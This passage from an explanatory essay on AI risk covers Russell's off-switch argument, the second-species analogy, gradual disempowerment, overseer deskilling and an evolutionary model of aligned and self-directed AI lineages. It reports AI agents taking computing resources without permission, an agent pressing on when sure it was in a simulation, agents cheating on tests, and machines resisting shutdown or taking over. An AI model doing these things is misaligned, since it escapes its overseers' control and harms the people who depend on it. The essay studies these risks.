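But people may not be able to control what they design. Carlsmith calls the comparison between evolution and machine learning "somewhat sobering". Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it produced people who use contraception. Similarly, rewarding a machine for one thing may give it a tendency to do another.

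*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) argues that machines need not develop goals of their own to be dangerous, because the danger can come from the goals people give them, even if a machine pursues those goals exactly. Russell compares this to the legend of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat. Switching the machine off might not be an easy remedy. A machine with the goal of fetching coffee will fail if somebody switches it off on the way, so it has a reason to prevent that, even if it has no fear of death.

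Russell's solution is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. Suppose a machine calculates that a plan has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 20 per cent chance of costing the owner 20. If it carries out the plan regardless, the average result is:

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

If the owner can stop the machine and always judges correctly, only good plans go ahead, and the average rises to 8. A machine that aims to give the owner what the owner wants therefore does better by leaving the off switch alone. If the machine were certain that the plan was good, it would gain nothing from letting the owner decide.

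The result depends on the owner's judgement. If the owner judges correctly with probability q, whether the plan is good or bad, the average becomes:

0.8 × 10 × q − 0.2 × 20 × (1 − q) = 12q − 4

This is more than 4 only if q is above two-thirds. So a machine would have a reason to ignore owners who were often wrong, and much more capable machines might judge many people to be wrong that often.

The incidents of 2026 have weakened but not refuted the objection that people can design machines to be safe. Mythos 5 kept going because it had become too confident that it was in a simulation, the kind of unjustified certainty that Russell wants to remove. People can shape how these systems behave through training, but not yet reliably. In one case at OpenAI, training made elaborate cheating more common, while Anthropic's later models did less harm than Mythos 5 in a simulated version of the exercise.

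### Power without money or hands

Intelligence is only one source of power. Grace lists others, including money, social standing, allies and a reputation for being trustworthy. AI systems do not usually own property or earn wages, and the income from their work goes to the people who own them. Intelligent machines could therefore do an enormous amount of work without gaining any power for themselves.

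Machines also depend on people physically. Data centres need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and people still run the power stations and the factories that make chips. A machine that got rid of people before other machines could do this work would soon stop running.

Ngo describes two ways in which machines might overcome these disadvantages. In a scenario from Paul Christiano, people gradually hand over companies and institutions to AI systems, until people could no longer recover if many of those systems failed together. Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describe a quicker route, in which a single system seizes control through a technological breakthrough, perhaps in biotechnology or hacking. Nobody can assess this route in detail, because it requires technology that does not yet exist.

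History suggests that a small group can take power by using other people's resources. In 1532 the conquistador Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with fewer than 200 men. His steel weapons and horses helped, but the Incas had also just fought a civil war, and many of their subjects joined the Spaniards. Ngo's lone visitor to the Stone Age might likewise do better by taking sides in an existing quarrel. Machines could easily find allies if rival countries or companies wanted their help, and those allies might ignore warning signs for fear of losing to a rival.

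Machines' physical dependence on humans would also protect humans better against extermination than against domination. Farmers depend on cattle for their living but still control them.

In 2026, AI agents gained computing resources without permission, including one of OpenAI's research clusters. So software can obtain some of what it needs to run even if it has no money or legal rights. But none of these incidents made the agents less dependent on power stations and repair crews. Staff at OpenAI and the AI Security Institute could still shut the agents down once they understood what was happening.

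### Species that live side by side

Most species neither exterminate nor subjugate one another, even when one is much stronger. Some pairs benefit each other. In the Ethiopian highlands, wolves walk among herds of gelada monkeys and mostly leave the young monkeys alone, apparently because rodents are easier to catch near the herds. People protect honeybees because they pollinate crops. Some species avoid others, as swimmers avoid jellyfish, and many ignore each other.

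Greater power need not lead to domination. If people invented a way to kill jellyfish instantly, they would probably use it only on the few that came near swimmers, because clearing the oceans would be a waste of effort. A more capable machine could likewise find it easier to cooperate with people or avoid them than to fight them, whatever its goals were.

Most pairs of species don't need the same things, so counting the pairs in which the weaker one survives exaggerates how safe it is to live beside a stronger species. People and plankton, for example, rarely compete. Large land animals did compete with people for land, or were worth eating, and most of the largest species have died out. Machines would need electricity, land and minerals, which people need too, so they could greatly harm people without any hostility, as farmers have harmed animals by ploughing their land. A useful species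 is safer, but perhaps only while it is useful. Honeybees might lose much of their protection if a machine could pollinate crops more cheaply.

Gorillas are a more hopeful case than Russell's use of them suggests. The number of mountain gorillas has grown from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than 1,000 now, largely because people pay guards and vets to protect them. Their survival still depends on what people want. If the analogy holds, people's fate under more powerful machines would also depend on the machines' goals, and people might be safe without being in control.

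People would also start from a much better position than gorillas did with early humans. They own the land and the power stations, can shape the machines in advance, and, unlike gorillas, can negotiate in words.

Grace also offers companies as an example of coexistence. They can do things that no individual can, and their goals do not exactly match the public's. The second-species argument would seem to imply that companies will destroy humanity, yet people live with them and mostly benefit from them. Ngo replies that people staff companies, which puts pressure on companies to respect human values. A group of AI systems would not be under the same pressure. This difference is real, but it will shrink if companies replace most of their staff with AI agents.

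The events of 2026 have barely affected the case for coexistence, because no machine has yet been powerful enough to choose between cooperating with humanity and pushing it aside. The agents that entered Hugging Face's systems behaved more like an indifferent species than a hostile one, because they were trying to pass a test and Hugging Face had something they could use.

### How far the analogy reaches

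Humans gained power over the fate of other species without planning to, and those species could do nothing to take it back. This shows that such dominance is possible, so the second-species argument gives people a good reason to be careful about building more capable agents. In a 2024 essay, Carlsmith calls a short version of the argument "very far from airtight logic" but still uses it when he has only two sentences to explain the danger.

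The analogy cannot show how likely machines are to dominate humans. Humans are the only species known to have gained this kind of dominance, and they rose under conditions very different from those in which people build machines. Klotz, who uses the biological record to question the value of general intelligence, accepts that inferences from evolved minds to artificial ones are "suggestive but imperfect", and that cumulative culture may change the odds of survival. Ngo answers doubts about the probability with a comparison from Russell. If a message from space announced that aliens would land within a century, people would prepare even if the message might be a hoax. But Ngo warns against using this reasoning to justify large efforts when the chance of catastrophe is far below 1 per cent.

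The gorilla analogy also cannot show what goals machines will have or when they might become powerful enough to matter. According to Ngo, whether people keep control of imperfectly aligned machines will depend on how fast AI improves, how well people can see what it is doing, how tightly they restrict its use, and whether they cooperate politically. Gorillas had no comparable means of protecting themselves. Engineers can already read every number inside an AI model and change any of them to see what happens, although they understand only a little of what the numbers do.

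## What happens when machines need people less than people need machines

Machines could gain power over people by outdoing them at science and strategy, but people could also lose power without any conflict with machines. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If machines could fill those roles more cheaply, governments and companies would have less reason to serve people.

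Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think people could lose their influence step by step, without anyone intending it, because each company or government that replaces people gains an advantage over those that do not. CBS News covered the idea in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026), quoting a researcher who calls it "a civilization-scale problem". According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), disempowerment is permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence, and even then they could be numerous and prosperous.

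### How a government could stop needing its citizens

In the United States, household spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and workers still receive most of the national income. A café sells coffee at a price ordinary workers can afford because they are its customers, and it pays wages because it needs staff. The café serves people's needs without anyone involved having to care about human welfare in general, which Kulveit and colleagues call implicit alignment. People also steer institutions explicitly, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company.

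The argument consists of six claims. The government of an imaginary country illustrates how each would work.

1. Large institutions serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees it. This government runs schools and hospitals and mostly obeys its own laws.
2. People keep it that way by voting, and also because it needs them. It lives on taxes from wages and spending, and its soldiers and officials are citizens who can refuse an order.
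3. AI reduces that need. Taxes on AI companies' profits replace taxes on wages, so the government loses little revenue if people are ill or badly educated. Drones and surveillance software replace most soldiers and police. Software decides routine legal cases in which a human official might have made an exception. Citizens still vote, but the government has much less to fear from a strike or a mutiny.
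4. AI helps institutions act on the bad incentives they already have. Most governments would like to avoid protests, and this one can now predict them and stop people from gathering.
5. Other institutions add to the problem. AI companies spend some of their profits on lobbying, as tobacco companies did for decades. If the government taxes the companies and pays everyone an income, people come to depend on the government just as it stops depending on them.
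6. People can no longer influence what happens to them. At best they live comfortably under an efficient government that they cannot change. At worst, machines outbid them for land and energy, and they struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy.

Culture could change in a similar way. An ideology that ruins its followers has usually died out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading one that no longer needs human followers.

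Claim 2 has some historical support. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought that states became more responsive to their people because they relied on them for taxes and soldiers. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) note that a state's influence used to rest on the size of its population. They expect its power to depend more on how many AI chips it has, because capable agents in effect turn capital into labour.

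The closest existing parallel is the rentier state, which lives mostly on income such as oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues describe such states as more independent of their citizens, because they collect little tax from them and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and is still one, so strong institutions can outlast some of the needs that helped create them. Pensioners are another encouraging case, because politicians court their votes even though most no longer work. Neither case is a full test, because Norway still needs workers and soldiers, and pensioners live among working people who expect to retire themselves.

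### Whether owning capital would protect people

People could lose their jobs and still own the machines. They would live on profits, as some shareholders do now, and in principle they could decide what the machines do. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, discusses companies that AI systems run for human owners. An owner who disliked the AI's decisions could take the company's assets as dividends and close it down. But if the company was doing well, the owner might let the AI spend some of the assets on its own aims, as a kind of salary. AI systems could come to control a good deal of wealth this way, with their owners' consent.

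Owning most of today's capital also does not guarantee owning most of tomorrow's. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position at the start of the Industrial Revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. Suppose people own all of an economy's capital, and total capital grows by 20 per cent a year, the low end of the growth that Growiec and colleagues forecast under full automation. If people's own holdings grow by only 5 per cent a year, because the fastest-growing businesses are new ones in which they have no stake, then after ten years people are 63 per cent richer but own only 26 per cent of the total, even though nobody has taken anything from them.

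The new owners might be other people. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a Britain that automates with AI from a foreign company. The company uses its fees to buy British businesses and ends up owning about 70 per cent of the country's capital, even though British output rises. Several of the simulated taxes cut that share to between 40 and 50 per cent. The simulation is evidence that ownership could become concentrated and that governments could limit this, but it does not cover ownership by machines.

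Property rights also need enforcement. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers an economy in which people and AI systems each build up their own capital, and finds that it could last only while the AI systems respected human property rights. Courts and police now enforce those rights. If courts and police no longer needed the public or answered to it, shares would be worth only what the people or machines running those institutions allowed. Ownership would therefore protect incomes for a time, but it protects influence poorly, and most people own little capital.

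### How overseers lose their skills

Voters and owners can steer machines only if somebody can tell when the machines are wrong. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the better an automatic system works, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared the operator is when it fails.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent may ask for permission so often that its user stops reading the requests. If the company then trains the next model on those approvals as signs of good work, the model may learn to write plans that are easy to approve, whether or not they are good.

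The best-known field evidence that skills fade comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that could become cancer and software can highlight possible ones on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a Polish study that compared doctors' unaided performance before and after their clinics introduced the software. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial in which doctors worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the results for experienced doctors working unaided.

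| | Polish study | Norwegian trial |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 19 | 6 |
| What counted as a success | Finding at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous | Finding at least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Success rate before using AI | 28.4 per cent | 28.3 per cent |
| Success rate after using AI | 22.4 per cent | 27.2 per cent |

The Polish study compared two three-month periods, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop. The Norwegian trial found no significant loss of skill, and its margin of error excludes a drop as large as the Polish one, although the two studies measured different things. The seven less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial found more polyps while using the software and were no worse after they stopped than before they started, but some of them did very few examinations in the last phase.

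Evidence from other fields is mixed. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), pilots who rely on automation largely keep their manual skills but get worse at noticing what is happening, diagnosing faults and deciding what to do next. Those are the skills an overseer needs. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites a study in which airline pilots lost fine manual skills too.

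In an experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, though this may be because weaker solvers asked more often. But according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), an OECD review reports a similar pattern in several studies, where generative AI improved people's work while they had it but left them no better, and sometimes worse, when they lost it.

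People therefore probably lose skills in some kinds of work, though there is too little evidence to say how fast. They may keep using AI even when they notice the loss. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), one participant said "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". Another said that people who did not use the tools would fall behind.

### Butler's conjecture as a model

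Samuel Butler thought machines would treat people kindly because the machines would depend on them. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, turned this conjecture into a mathematical model of evolution. They found that dependence can favour machines that help people, but only under conditions that may not last.

The model follows lineages, groups of AI copies that share a policy for how to behave, such as the successive versions of one company's AI model. A copy reproduces when the money or attention it earns supports more copies in the next period. An aligned copy uses some of its resources to provide a service to people, such as public health work, while a self-directed copy uses all of its resources to produce more copies. The policy sets the share of copies that are aligned.

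The model shows a gap in Butler's reasoning. If aligned copies keep human engineers healthy, the engineers can repair every lineage's machines, including those of lineages that did nothing to help. Only the helpful lineages use resources to support the engineers, but their rivals benefit too, so the rivals outgrow them.

Lo and Zhao's answer depends on shared failures. Copies in a lineage use the same trained weights and often the same data centres, so one fault can disable them all. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI had about 10,000 agents working at once on a single mathematical problem. After a shared failure, people decide which copies to restore. If they mainly restore copies that have helped them, which Lo and Zhao call targeting, then alignment works like insurance, because it is a disadvantage in normal periods but helps copies recover after a shock.

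### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose, using numbers that are not from the paper, that in a normal period a self-directed copy leaves 2 copies and an aligned one leaves 1.5. On average, one period in ten brings a shock, after which people restore every aligned copy and no self-directed ones, so each aligned copy leaves 1 and each self-directed copy leaves 0. If f is the aligned share, the lineage's size is multiplied by 2 − 0.5f in a normal period and by f in a shock.

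| Aligned share | Normal period | Shock | Nine normal periods and one shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 2.0 | × 0 | × 0 |
| 20 per cent | × 1.9 | × 0.2 | × 65 |
| 40 per cent | × 1.8 | × 0.4 | × 79 |
| 60 per cent | × 1.7 | × 0.6 | × 71 |
| 100 per cent | × 1.5 | × 1.0 | × 38 |

A self-directed copy leaves 1.8 copies on average and an aligned copy only 1.45. But growth multiplies from one period to the next, so a lineage with no aligned copies disappears in the first shock, however large it has become. The long-run growth rate is:

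0.9 ln(2 − 0.5f) + 0.1 ln(f)

A lineage's long-run growth rate is highest when a small increase in its aligned share, f, gains as much in shocks as it loses in normal periods. This means 0.1/f = 0.45/(2 − 0.5f), so f = 0.4, and the fastest-growing lineage is 40 per cent aligned.

If self-directed copies can partly restore themselves, so that each leaves 0.1 copies after a shock, the best aligned share falls to 30 per cent. If each can leave about 0.31, the best share falls to zero, even though aligned copies, restored by people, would still leave three times as many. Lo and Zhao let both kinds of copy restore themselves, which would raise the 30 per cent to 31 per cent and the 0.31 to 0.44.

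Alignment gives copies less protection if people sometimes mistakenly restore self-directed copies and overlook aligned ones. With the original numbers and no self-restoration, aligned copies would survive in the long run only if people made the right choice more than about 76 per cent of the time.

### How the incentive to help people disappears

A lineage can also use some of its output to protect itself. In the illustration, an aligned copy gives up a quarter of its output and gets one restored copy after a shock, a return of four to one. If output used for backups and repair robots returned more than that, the fastest-growing lineage would switch entirely to protecting itself. In Lo and Zhao's model, alignment falls to zero as soon as self-protection gives the higher return.

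Adding copies has a similar effect, even without new technology. If the number of human engineers stays the same while the number of copies doubles, each copy gets half as much help on average. Any ability the copies have to restore themselves then matters more, and alignment becomes less worthwhile.

Even if AI systems stay dependent on people, people may stop targeting, which means restoring only the systems that have been helpful. Finding out which systems have been helpful takes time and money. If a few customers study a system's record and drop it when it does harm, customers who studied nothing benefit just as much. Lo and Zhao include both people who target and people who restore systems indiscriminately. When everyone shares the benefits equally, the people who target have fewer descendants because only they spend the time and money, so they gradually disappear, and alignment disappears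 with them.

Targeting can last if the people who do it keep some of the benefit for themselves. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that fully aligned AI would be worth 10 to each person and that checking costs 0.5. With 40 per cent of copies aligned, a person who keeps a tenth of the benefit gains 0.4 by checking, which is less than the cost. A person who keeps a quarter gains 1, which is more than the cost. But targeting also needs enough people to check, because when too few do, no copies are aligned and there is no benefit to keep.

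Partial alignment may also not be enough. In the model, self-directed copies harm people, and the harm grows as AI becomes more abundant, so a lineage can stay partly aligned while the human population shrinks. When AI systems can restore themselves and the human ability to help them grows with the population, the outcome can depend on chance. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, varying only when shocks occurred. In 52 per cent of them, alignment took ten human generations or fewer to reach a level that let the human population keep growing.

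Butler was partly right about total dependence. In the model, AI systems that cannot restore themselves at all cannot drive humanity to extinction. A shrinking human population repairs fewer machines, later shocks destroy the machines, and people recover. However, people could still go through repeated collapses.

Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 combinations of values for the unknown quantities. In 2.4 per cent of them, there was enough alignment for humanity to survive alongside ever more AI. The figure rose to 36 per cent when people also rewarded aligned copies in normal periods with extra resources worth 20 per cent of a copy's output. They warn against reading these percentages as probabilities, because nobody knows realistic ranges for the values.

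### Whether natural selection or companies decide

The model's most doubtful assumption is that AI lineages compete somewhat as organisms do. At present, companies choose which AI models to train, sell and retire. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that people will decide, at least at first, which lineages get computing power. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), the main selection pressure on today's most powerful systems is training, although replacement by developers and users after release could matter more in future.

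*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) concludes that people need not fear that AI systems will want to dominate them. Animals evolved to compete for resources, whereas developers select AI for being useful and agreeable. That is a good reason to doubt that AI systems share animals' drives, but they are still shaped by selection. Farmers changed cattle by choosing which ones bred, and the effect of developers' choices on AI likewise depends on which behaviour they reward.

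A company's choice is an imperfect substitute for targeting, because profitable systems do not always do people good. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew an older model, GPT-4o, then brought it back for paying customers within days after users complained, many of them because they missed its warmth. Earlier that year, OpenAI had rolled back an update to the same model because it flattered users too much. Users got back the system they preferred, but people can prefer a system that doesn't benefit them. Companies also control whether a model is restored, so the survival of a lineage depends more on them than on the public.

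The shocks are speculative too. Lo and Zhao say they know of no recorded failure that eliminated every copy except those people restored. Companies keep backups of a model's weights, so a crash usually causes only a delay. Government orders or a company's bankruptcy might be closer to a real shock.

Copies may not choose independently either. If every copy in a lineage did the same thing, the lineage could not spread its risk by mixing the two kinds of behaviour. In the illustration, a fully aligned lineage multiplies by 38 over the ten periods. A fully self-directed lineage grows more than that if each copy leaves, on average, more than about 0.075 copies after a shock, compared with the 0.31 needed when copies act separately. The agents that worked together against Hugging Face were probably somewhere between acting identically and acting independently.

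Human evolution is also too slow for targeting to decline as the model describes. The human types in the model spread only through births, over generations of 25 to 30 years, while laws and habits can change within a few years. The result makes more sense as a warning about free riding. A company or country that pays for careful evaluation of AI gives its rivals much of the benefit, so too few may do it. Selection among AI systems can also be slow. In three simulated cases, alignment took 12 to 45 human generations, or at least 300 years, to come close to its long-run level. The model is more useful for identifying which conditions matter than for predicting when anything will happen.

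### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenario, companies replace workers, gain influence and use it to replace more workers, but workers do not organize effective opposition. Jedlička considers this a form of technological determinism. Borrowing an image from the historian Alex Roland, he argues that a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. He also thinks that people's expectations of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict before such AI exists.

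This criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and resist, and answer that each institution's drift would weaken the others' ability to respond. But they mostly treat resistance as losing to competition, and people have sometimes won such contests, as when governments phased out CFCs. Jedlička's point makes the outcome less predictable, but conflict could still end badly for workers, particularly if it came after their strikes had lost their power.

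Another objection is that the change may not be gradual. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models how firms combine people and AI. If mixed teams work well, firms reduce their human staff gradually. If firms do better with only people or only machines, companies staffed by people can survive until AI becomes cheaper, and then all go out of business at about the same time. Sudden job losses would be easier to notice and would probably provoke more opposition, but would leave less time to prepare.

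It is also unclear how anyone could show that gradual disempowerment was happening. Wages could fall, or officials could rely on software, without voters losing power. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the share of major company decisions that AI systems make, AI's share of the economy, and how complicated laws have become. None of these directly measures how much influence people have. For example, a law may be complicated because lobbyists wrote it.

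### What would preserve human independence

Organisations can preserve some skills cheaply. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly work without AI and take turns overseeing it. Managers can also plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them, and assign the review to someone who does not benefit from approving the result. However, some people dislike tools that make them think harder, and tracking reviewers can turn into workplace surveillance. According to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), loss of skill depends on how people use AI, so tool design can reduce it.

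Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that people judge the results a search engine returns, whereas with an agent they authorise actions that may be hard to undo. This reply is strongest for long tasks, because a person can often check a single answer by looking it up but has to understand the work to check a thousand steps.

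Without intervention, people may keep too little independence from AI. Lo and Zhao treat the ability to manage without AI as insurance and calculate how much of it natural selection would favour. The share of people who stay independent equals the chance of a serious AI failure in a generation divided by the proportion by which independence reduces a person's number of descendants. If the chance is 10 per cent and the reduction is 30 per cent, a third of people stay independent. If AI becomes more reliable and the chance falls to 3 per cent, only a tenth do. That share might suit each person but leave too few people able to control AI. Governments could pay for more independence, as some pay farmers to keep land in use or hold emergency stocks of grain.

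Rules on AI systems can help while somebody enforces them, but harsher rules are not always better. In Lo and Zhao's example, inspectors misjudge one system in ten. A penalty that cuts a harmful system's reproduction by less than about 12 per cent is too weak to make helping people worthwhile. A penalty above about 56 per cent makes pretending to help more advantageous than helping, because the inspectors also punish some honest systems by mistake. The rules have no effect after they end. If helping people reduces output by 5 per cent and AI goes through 50 generations in one human generation, the ratio of fully aligned systems to self-directed ones falls to about 8 per cent of its former level in that time.

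The model also gives people a reason to keep control of repair, because alignment fails in the illustration when AI systems can restore enough of themselves without human help. People could therefore keep backups, power supplies and chip factories under human control for as long as possible, even after machines could run them more cheaply. But a company that automated its repairs would undercut one that did not.

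Kulveit and colleagues propose broader measures, including compulsory human approval for critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue to support people, and limits on what AI systems may own. They also suggest faster democratic procedures and AI delegates that represent individual people's interests. They regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, because the more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it. If only one country kept people in charge, it could also fall behind the others, so the measures would need international agreement. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.
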